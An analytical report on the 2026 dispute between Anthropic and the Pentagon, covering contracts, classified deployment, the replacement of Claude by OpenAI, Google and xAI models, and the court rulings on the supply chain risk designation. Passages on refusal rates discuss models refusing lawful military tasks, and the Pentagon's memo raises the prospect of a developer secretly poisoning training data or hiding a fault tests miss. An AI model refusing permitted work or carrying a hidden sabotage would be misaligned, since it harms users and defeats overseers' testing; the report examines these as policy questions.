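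These were prototype agreements, which pay for research, development and prototypes, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains. They did not put a model on any network, and classified deployment needed further amendments. On 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed the amendment that opened classified networks to its models, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). When that article appeared, the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for Google and xAI.

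The Pentagon was also slow to add suppliers to GenAI.mil, the platform it launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon soon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they had only recently come online.

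| What one counts, as of 27 February 2026 | Number | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements from July 2025 | 4 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Frontier models working on GenAI.mil | 1 | Google (OpenAI and xAI announced) |
| Frontier models working on classified networks | 1 | Anthropic (OpenAI signed that day) |

The middle row understates how many models were available for unclassified work. According to CDAO's July notice, military commands could already use many recent models through Ask Sage, a commercial service that the Army had adopted. Claude was the only frontier model available to analysts working with secret intelligence.

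### What kept the other three off the classified networks

Security accreditation was one obstacle. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, and only Levels 6 and 7 can hold classified information (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June 2025 Claude received direct authorisation for Levels 4 and 5, the highest for unclassified data. On classified networks it ran through the systems of Anthropic's partners. A company that began an 18-month clearance process on the day of the July awards would have finished in January 2027. Rivals gained access sooner, so not every company had to wait as long as Anthropic did, and some may already have held clearances.

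Each new model also needs its own approval. The district court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations before a new Claude model goes into operational use. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of humans and with baseline results. A model from another developer would presumably need at least as much testing, and the evaluators would be less familiar with how it fails.

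A commercial model may need adapting before it is useful to a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. OpenAI still had such work ahead of it in February 2026. A contract document obtained by The Intercept lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that phrase and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The amendment of 27 February also has a heading about testing and refining these models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

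Integration into other software matters as much as the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analysts use to combine intelligence and plan operations, had Claude built in. Moving to another model meant connecting it to the same data and checking that each task still worked. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude on a home computer, because GenAI.mil had no connection to the official's inbox and no interface for other programs. This is one person's estimate about unclassified work, but it suggests that a capable model in a chat window alone is a poor substitute for one built into the tools people use.

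There is less public evidence about staff habits. People who work with one model for months learn how to phrase requests and when to distrust its answers. Michael told reporters that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude "each have different attributes depending on the mission", which implies that users who switch would have to relearn some of this. Retraining would slow a move to another supplier but seems unlikely to prevent one.

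The other suppliers might not have accepted the Pentagon's terms either. Eight days before the deadline, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns about how the military might use their models. The companies may also have feared an engineers' revolt like the one at Google in 2018.

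### The negotiation

The failed talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025 and were at first about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Intercept, the deal that finally failed was for classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the term to cover all versions of Claude, so it would also have affected the classified work already running through Palantir.

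From December to March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended in surveillance work, and that existing law was not written with AI in mind. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic added that giving up its limits on these two uses would contradict the purpose for which it was founded. Better models could resolve the concerns about reliability but not this last objection.

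The two sides disagree about what Anthropic asked for at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. In his memo recommending the designation, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy, and it treated the proposal as an offer of flexibility. Both readings have some merit. Allowing exceptions by telephone is less restrictive than a flat ban, but it would still require an officer to get a company's permission during an operation.

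On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be written into every AI contract, which left Michael little room to grant Anthropic an exception. Six days later, Amodei sent a detailed proposal for the two limits, offering it "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. By then the argument was becoming public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and press reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

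Questions about Venezuela worsened the dispute. In February, the press reported that US forces had used Claude in their intervention there in January. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of their technology during active military operations, although their terms clearly permitted it. He said in a later declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a company that supplies operational support software to the Pentagon. The ruling that describes this exchange does not name the operation or the supplier, but the account fits what the press had reported about Venezuela and Palantir.

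Amodei wrote on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", and the government did not dispute in court that he had already told the Pentagon that the company had not objected to this one. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. On this evidence, someone at Anthropic asked a question and the operation went ahead unaffected. Still, a commander with only one model might reasonably take such a question as a warning that Anthropic could object to a later operation.

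Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported Michael's claim that the court's March ruling contained "dozens of factual errors", but the court recorded in August that the government had not disputed Heck's description of the meeting.

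Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help with a transition, including by keeping Claude available under the same two limits for as long as it took.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later, but the talks continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

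### How much power Anthropic had

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks and still lost the customer, although a sole supplier is normally in a strong position. One reason is that it could not interrupt the service. The district court found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records for them. It could only decline to supply the next model or to renew its agreements, whereas SpaceX could refuse Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian operation.

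That still mattered because models go out of date quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that discussion at a D.C. Circuit hearing in May turned to how different AI would be in three months. A military that had to keep an old model while its adversaries adopted new ones would fall behind, though it would take months.

Anthropic's offer of a smooth transition weakened its position further by removing the main drawback of letting the company go. If the Pentagon needed the whole six-month phase-out to replace Claude, an immediate exit would have left it without a model for six months. Anthropic promised to stay until the replacement was ready, so the Pentagon would have had no gap. The promise was also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was holding the military hostage.

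Hegseth's two threats suggest that the Pentagon nevertheless felt dependent on Claude. If other vendors could have done the same work that week, he would have had no reason to consider compelling Anthropic to do it. He may have been bluffing about the alternatives, or meant companies that could take over in a few months. The Pentagon's later behaviour also suggests dependence. US Central Command still used Claude to help identify targets in Iran after Hegseth announced the ban, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by The Intercept.

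### A supplier the Pentagon could not trust, or a purchasing mistake

Defenders of the designation cite the military's dependence on Claude as a reason for it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a "mission-critical" vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer at the May hearing, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". With a single supplier, even a small new restriction could leave the military with no other model for the restricted task. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but also thought that Claude posed some real concerns about the vendor's reliability. The D.C. Circuit held in September that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

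The history gives less support to Swingle's prediction. Anthropic had kept the same two limits since Claude entered military use and was removing others. It might have added restrictions later, as any company might, but it couldn't have altered a model the Pentagon was already running, and the Pentagon would have had some time to respond.

In September 2026 Michael told reporters that one of the Pentagon's mistakes, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", was being "solely reliant on one model". He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another that failed to keep up with the frontier. This concern applies even without usage restrictions, since a supplier that accepted every lawful use could still fall behind its competitors, go bankrupt or suffer a security breach, and a military with no alternative would be just as exposed.

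Officials had time to correct the mistake of relying on one model. The February deadline came fifteen months after Claude arrived through Palantir and more than seven months after the July prototype agreements with four developers. Not all of the delay was their fault, since two of Claude's rivals had only recently opened to military work and accreditation is slow. Even so, only one of the four developers had a model on classified networks by February.

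The Pentagon's worry can be reasonable even if the Pentagon caused the problem. In February 2026 it depended on a company whose terms it rejected. Adding a second supplier would have addressed that worry and the ones Michael raised in September, whereas excluding Anthropic removed the only model in use. Trump and Hegseth both allowed a phase-out period, presumably for this reason. A defender might answer that officials had spent seven months without getting a second model onto the classified networks, and that only a presidential order made them hurry. Giving notice that Anthropic's work would end in six months would have set the same deadline.

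## Replacing Claude: who took over, on what terms and how fast

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, most of them immediately. PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to phase out the product, which was already part of its military platforms. By early October, a little over seven months after the order, the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude, and it had agreements to run models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX on its classified networks.

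None of the earlier refusals by Google, Microsoft and SpaceX involved a frontier model, so this case is better evidence on whether a military can replace one. The evidence is still flawed, because the Pentagon switched while an exclusion order was in force and could not choose to keep Claude longer.

### Eight companies, three frontier models

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the morning's press release listed seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Pentagon's technology office added Oracle in a post on X later that day. The agreements covered Impact Level 6, which is for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7, which is for more sensitive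 systems.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* called all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". That label is too broad, since Oracle rents out computing power, NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft are chiefly cloud companies in this market. Amazon's cloud had already carried Claude. Such companies give a model a route onto a classified network, but another data centre doesn't replace the model an analyst has lost.

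*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) singled out OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then included Grok's maker xAI, as the companies bringing top-tier models. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, could become a fourth. A very generous count would reach seven by adding Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also develop their own models, and would exclude only Oracle. But three is the most useful number, because accounts of what replaced Claude name ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

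xAI appears to have agreed first. Axios reported on 23 February that the company would let the military use Grok in classified systems, and OpenAI signed its contract amendment four days later. Grok's actual arrival is harder to date. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that the Pentagon had deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX for military scenarios before the May agreements, which extended their use to everyday operations. Since Claude was the only frontier model working on classified networks at the end of February, Grok cannot have reached them before March. Press reports of Google's agreement appeared in the last days of April.

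| Date in 2026 | Company and model | Network | Terms, as far as known | Frontier developers with classified access or an agreement for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 February | Anthropic (Claude) | Classified, through partners | Anthropic's policy, with two limits the Pentagon rejected | 1 |
| 23 February (reported) | xAI (Grok) | Classified | Contract not released | 2 |
| 27 February | OpenAI (GPT models) | Classified | All lawful purposes, with OpenAI's safeguards | 3 |
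| By 1 May | SpaceX (Grok), Google (Gemini) | Classified, Levels 6 and 7 | "Lawful operational use" | 4, including Anthropic |
| 1 May | Reflection, a possible fourth replacement | Classified, Levels 6 and 7 | "Lawful operational use" | 4 |
| 1 May | Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle (mainly cloud and chips) | Classified, Levels 6 and 7 | "Lawful operational use" | 4 |
| 31 August | OpenAI (ChatGPT Mil) and SpaceX (Grok) join Google (Gemini) | GenAI.mil, Level 5, unclassified | The Pentagon's general demand for all lawful uses | 4 |
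| 5 October | Anthropic (Claude) reported out of use | All | None | 3 |

All three developers that had won Pentagon agreements alongside Anthropic in July 2025 accepted the Pentagon's wording. If each supplier independently kept a restriction with probability 0.8, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all three would give way would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Either these companies were much more willing to accept the term than that assumption allows, or something pushed them in the same direction. A single large buyer making the same demand of everyone might have been enough. A company could also accept the wording and still keep some limits, as OpenAI's contract shows.

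### Seven months to remove one model

The Pentagon's removal order allowed 180 days, a period that ended on 31 August if counted from the formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March. The date fits the account in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, where the Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the BBC, wrote that the Pentagon had planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the target because several of its systems contained Claude.

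Only occasional public reports showed how the replacement was progressing. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. On 10 September Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all of the work on Palantir's platforms, including the Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. Ferreira's *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (2026) relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude completely. The BBC report came 220 days after Trump's order and five weeks after the end of August.

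Michael's 90% might be a share of systems, users or the volume of work, and these shares could differ widely. If most of the use was in Maven, moving that one platform would account for much of the total.

Maven looked like one of the harder systems to move. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. A prompt that reliably produces a usable summary from one model may produce something too long or in the wrong format from another, which can cause later steps in the workflow to fail. Engineers therefore have to rewrite and retest the whole sequence. Yet Maven's move was finished by July at the latest, if "months" means at least two, probably in part because a single company runs the software and had a valuable contract to protect. The remaining 10% may have consisted of many smaller systems with different owners,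 each needing its own fixes.

That last part of the work is needed more for excluding a vendor than for replacing it. A buyer who switches voluntarily can stop once the important tasks run on the new model, and can leave the old one in a minor tool until that tool is replaced for other reasons. An exclusion order requires the buyer to find and remove every copy. When Michael spoke, the Pentagon had already done most of what a voluntary switch would have required.

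The financial cost is harder to trace than the time. It would include rewriting workflows, repeating security tests, retraining staff and perhaps paying for two models at once. Palantir and other contractors would have paid some of this, at least at first, so even a complete list of Pentagon spending on the migration would understate the total.

### How much the exclusion order sped things up

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers a rough comparison. It is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini there, but the two models were not added until 31 August 2026, almost nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Security testing seems to account for much of the delay, since Tucker (2026)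 wrote in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that approval followed months of it.

Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, because the dispute stopped the plan to add it. The Pentagon had nothing to remove there and no removal deadline, and it took longer to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, at a lower security level, than to replace Claude at higher ones. Hegseth's January memo had asked for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. The difference in speed suggests that the exclusion order sped up the classified work, since classified networks normally take longer to reach. But officials may have given GenAI.mil a lower priority while they worked on replacing Claude, in which case the order sped up one project by delaying another.

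The pace of new agreements also picked up. After the July 2025 awards, 224 days passed before Axios reported that a second developer, xAI, had agreed to classified use. Within another 67 days, the Pentagon had agreements with all three of Anthropic's rivals. The order may have contributed, but only Google's agreement clearly came after it. The news about xAI came four days before the order, and OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline, so OpenAI and the Pentagon must have negotiated most of the amendment before the order existed. The prospect of losing Claude may have hurried the Pentagon, and a decision not to renew would also have created that prospect.

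Exclusion could have slowed the switch in another way, because an office that expected a court to restore Claude had a reason to put off expensive changes. A California judge gave such offices some encouragement in the last week of August by ruling against the designation. But the exclusion under the 2018 supply chain law stayed in force, and a federal appeals court upheld it on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. By then the migration was almost complete.

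The order was in force throughout, so this case cannot show how long an unforced switch would have taken. The earlier cases suggest a time similar to the seven months here. Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice in 2018, and Israel's military needed about half a year to move a large share of its systems away from Microsoft. But these were different products, and image recognition software in 2018 was much less integrated with other work than Claude was.

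### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "have liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". If he is right, the Pentagon lost little by switching, at least on Maven. His account is the strongest available support for the view that the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere without excluding anyone.

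This evidence warrants caution because Michael had recommended the designation, had an interest in its success, and was passing on other people's impressions rather than test results. Officers who missed Claude had little reason to tell him. Users were also comparing Claude with "newer versions" of ChatGPT. If the Pentagon had stopped updating Claude after February, their version was at least six months old, and ChatGPT might well have won even if both companies were equally good. A faster model is also not necessarily more accurate. Speed suits someone sorting many messages, but an analyst preparing a list of targets would probably accept a longer wait for fewer mistakes.

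A better comparison would give models of the same age the same realistic tasks, with graders who did not know which model had produced which answer. The Pentagon does something close to this before it approves a new model, so it may well have such results, though they would probably be classified.

The US official who worked far faster with Claude at home blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, including any way to build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). This does not necessarily contradict Michael, because the official did not claim that Claude was the better model and might have been just as fast with ChatGPT at home. The official made these remarks less than two weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, so the wider choice of models had not solved the problem. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and the Pentagon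 said further features would come over time.

Michael's argument for using several models also complicates his case for excluding Anthropic. He said the industry's leader changes "every month", and perhaps every week. A buyer who believes this should want access to every developer that might take the lead. The Pentagon is much safer with three suppliers than it was with one, but it will still lack the best model whenever Anthropic has it.

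### What happened to the two limits

Anthropic lost its military business over two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On the day of the deadline, Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon denied intending to use AI for either purpose and that OpenAI said it had the same limits. If all three organisations meant what they said, they agreed about which uses to avoid but disagreed about who should have the power to rule them out.

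OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits all lawful uses and then adds safeguards, which is the opposite default to Anthropic's. Rosen noted that the parties negotiated the safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
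| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Restrictions that rely on existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Surveillance of foreigners | No ban on mass surveillance | No ban on mass surveillance |
| Control while the model runs | Trained refusals | Trained refusals, cloud-only hosting, classifiers and OpenAI's own engineers |

The two companies' surveillance terms overlap a good deal. OpenAI's published wording also counts deliberate tracking of Americans through commercially bought personal data as surveillance, which covers much of the practice Amodei had warned about. The terms differ in borderline cases. If the Pentagon's lawyers concluded that a programme was lawful and that any collection of Americans' data was unintentional, OpenAI's clause might allow it. Anthropic could have objected to the programme's scale without having to win a legal argument.

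The difference is larger for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires rigorous testing before deployment but does not ban them outright. A weapon could pass the directive's tests and reviews and still break Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's cloud-only rule keeps its models out of weapons that must work without a data link, but it may not keep them out of weapons with a reliable connection.

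In one respect, the Pentagon accepted more interference from OpenAI than it had faced from Anthropic. OpenAI's classifiers could stop a request in the middle of an operation, while Anthropic could not intervene once a model was in use. Pentagon officials described the danger of such a stoppage when they defended the designation. They may have judged the danger smaller with OpenAI because it had conceded the principle of lawful use, or the unpublished parts of the contract may limit what the classifiers can block.

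A version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which is among the records The Intercept obtained, contains a clause on "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version that day. OpenAI, however, insists that the signed contract does not contain the phrase.

The records give some reason to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked for final, signed contracts only, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. The government lawyer confirmed the version with the clause, then disowned it within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. Still, an agency could easily release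 the wrong file by mistake, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the full contract would quickly show if it were false. It remains unclear whether OpenAI signed the clause, but even by the company's own account, the Pentagon asked for it.

OpenAI apparently agreed to P00003 three weeks before it signed the amendment for classified networks, so the clause may have concerned an earlier stage of the work. Whether P00003 contains the clause would not show what the later amendment requires.

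A low refusal rate would not necessarily remove OpenAI's limits. If one request in 10,000 concerned a forbidden use, a model that refused exactly those requests would have a minimal refusal rate of 0.01%. Most refusals that annoy military users are probably of another kind, such as a model declining to summarise a report because it describes an explosive. Anthropic itself had advertised that Claude Gov would "refuse less". The clause threatens the limits if the Pentagon can count a justified refusal as a defect and demand that OpenAI retrain the model to comply. A contract could prevent this by excluding refusals of specific uses from the rate.

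For OpenAI, the switch mostly moved the restrictions into wording that depends on the law and into technical controls. The terms for Google and SpaceX are less clear. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all eight companies in the May announcement had agreed to deployment "for lawful operational use", a phrase that leaves no obvious room for a developer's own prohibitions. Google or SpaceX might have negotiated safeguards like OpenAI's, but the government had not released their matching 2026 amendments when The Intercept published its records in September.

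OpenAI's safeguards could matter less because the other two models are available on the same networks. If ChatGPT refuses a task, a user with access to Grok can try again there. The Pentagon told Vincent that it was building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier, and the same design lets its staff switch between suppliers in minutes. A restriction then stops a use only if every available developer adopts and enforces it. OpenAI can still keep its own model out of work it objects to, as Google did with Maven, but this would not prevent the work.

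SpaceX has limited the use of Starlink in Ukraine, which might worry a buyer that fears interruptions. But it later let the US government decide how to use equipment bought through Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Vincent named the supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil as Starshield AI. If the Grok contract follows the same pattern, the Pentagon may have at least one frontier model whose developer has kept no say over lawful uses.

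## The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the California ruling

The Pentagon could have replaced Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions. Between 27 February and 4 March 2026, the government went further and took three measures, which Anthropic challenged in a federal court in California. The measures differed greatly in scope, and only the narrowest relied on a statute.

### Three measures and whom they reached

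In a Truth Social post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and other agencies already using Claude had six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. The order covered far more than military work, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the day Trump issued the order.

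Hegseth announced on X that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that wording, a defence contractor could not even run its customer service chatbot on Claude. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law authorising the ban.

The section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March and Anthropic received the next day, was much narrower than the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It barred Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It did not affect other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. The exclusion was permanent, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon. A second letter excluded the company under the 2018 supply chain law, and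 Anthropic had to challenge that exclusion in a different court.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". That instruction went beyond the national security systems that section 3252 covers.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's first reason was about who decides how the armed forces fight. Unlike military officers, a company's executives don't answer to an elected president. If a vendor can forbid something the law allows, it can overrule a lawful order, which is why the Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to insert itself into the chain of command.

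That is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but to justify the designation, the Pentagon also needed a danger that would remain after it had rejected them. Michael described one in a four-page memo dated 2 March: a hostile developer could "subtly poison" the training data, because nobody outside the company can fully check how training has shaped a model. At a hearing in July, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware. A better contract would not protect against a change that the military's testers could not see, so the military had to trust the developer. The Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic, which had refused its terms, criticised the department in the press during private talks and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

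The government also argued that even if it stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still enter military systems inside another company's product. Claude had first reached the Pentagon this way, through Palantir.

The argument about opacity is serious, because tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, but it applies to every frontier model. The government conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. Only the loss of trust was specific to Anthropic, so the case for the designation depended on whether a vendor's refusal and public criticism are evidence that it might sabotage its product.

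### The March injunction

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the case went to Judge Rita Lin. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer said he knew of no statute that authorised Hegseth's statement and agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to a court order against the statement, saying that the Pentagon was still assessing the situation.

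Two days later Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a plaintiff who is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's statement or the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other AI providers by lawful means. The Pentagon had already begun such a move.

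Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could seek emergency relief from a higher court. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the parallel exclusion.

### What Anthropic could control

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour on 27 August, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. One of those facts was that Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means after deployment, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

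These findings contradicted the main warning in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael repeated it in a declaration to the court on 17 March. After Anthropic explained how the Pentagon's systems worked, he dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week after the first, and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

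Claude could still refuse some tasks because of its training, as the D.C. Circuit later pointed out. But the Pentagon could test each new model, find many such refusals in advance, and decline the model. A deliberately hidden fault would be harder to find. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a fault, and that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found no sign of tampering.

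### A statute aimed at sabotage

Section 3252 dates from a defence bill that Congress considered in 2010, when senators worried that suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary could sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on the system or interfere with its use. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

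Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". The argument has some merit, since a system that is not allowed to perform a lawful task is less useful to its owner. But the definition also requires that an adversary sabotage or subvert the system. Lin read those words as covering hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them for months. She saw no reason to think that a company willing to argue in public would secretly damage its own product. Under her reading, the government could still act against a US company if it had evidence of planned sabotage. In March she had assumed, without deciding, that a domestic company can be an "adversary".

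The statute also sets out steps that the defence secretary must take before excluding a company:

| What the law requires | What the Pentagon did, according to the August ruling |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, under Pentagon regulations | Michael, the research and engineering chief, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic |
| A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Hegseth stated this, but the record discusses no alternatives |
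| Notice to congressional committees, including the alternatives considered | Hegseth sent six identical letters that named none |

Michael said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI risks, but the Pentagon did not show that it had changed the regulation. His memo was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin concluded that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made.

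The law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, so whether it could simply switch suppliers is a legal question. Lin pointed out that no one disputed the Pentagon's power to remove Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. When the government raised the problem of subcontractors, she answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. This answer is less convincing than the rest of her reasoning, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and contractors may be able to buy Claude as one. Still, the Pentagon could forbid the use of Claude in a particular contract without designating any company.

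Excluding Anthropic could not protect the Pentagon on 27 February, because the order came with a six-month phase-out. So even if the Pentagon had no replacement ready that day, that would not be a reason to prefer exclusion to switching suppliers.

### Punishment for speech

Anthropic's strongest constitutional claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking. To win, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had stayed silent.

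Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had argued publicly about how far a government should use AI for surveillance and war. She identified the officials' motive from their own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had, however, accepted the restrictions themselves for about two years.

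The timing is weaker evidence than the memo. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was fairly new, so Anthropic's refusal came at about the same time as the public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February also set only one condition, accepting the contract term. This suggests that Anthropic could have escaped the designation by signing, whatever it said in public. The government made this argument in March. By the summer, however, it was arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this to mean that signing would not have been enough. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the change weakened the government's case that the contract dispute alone had caused the designation.

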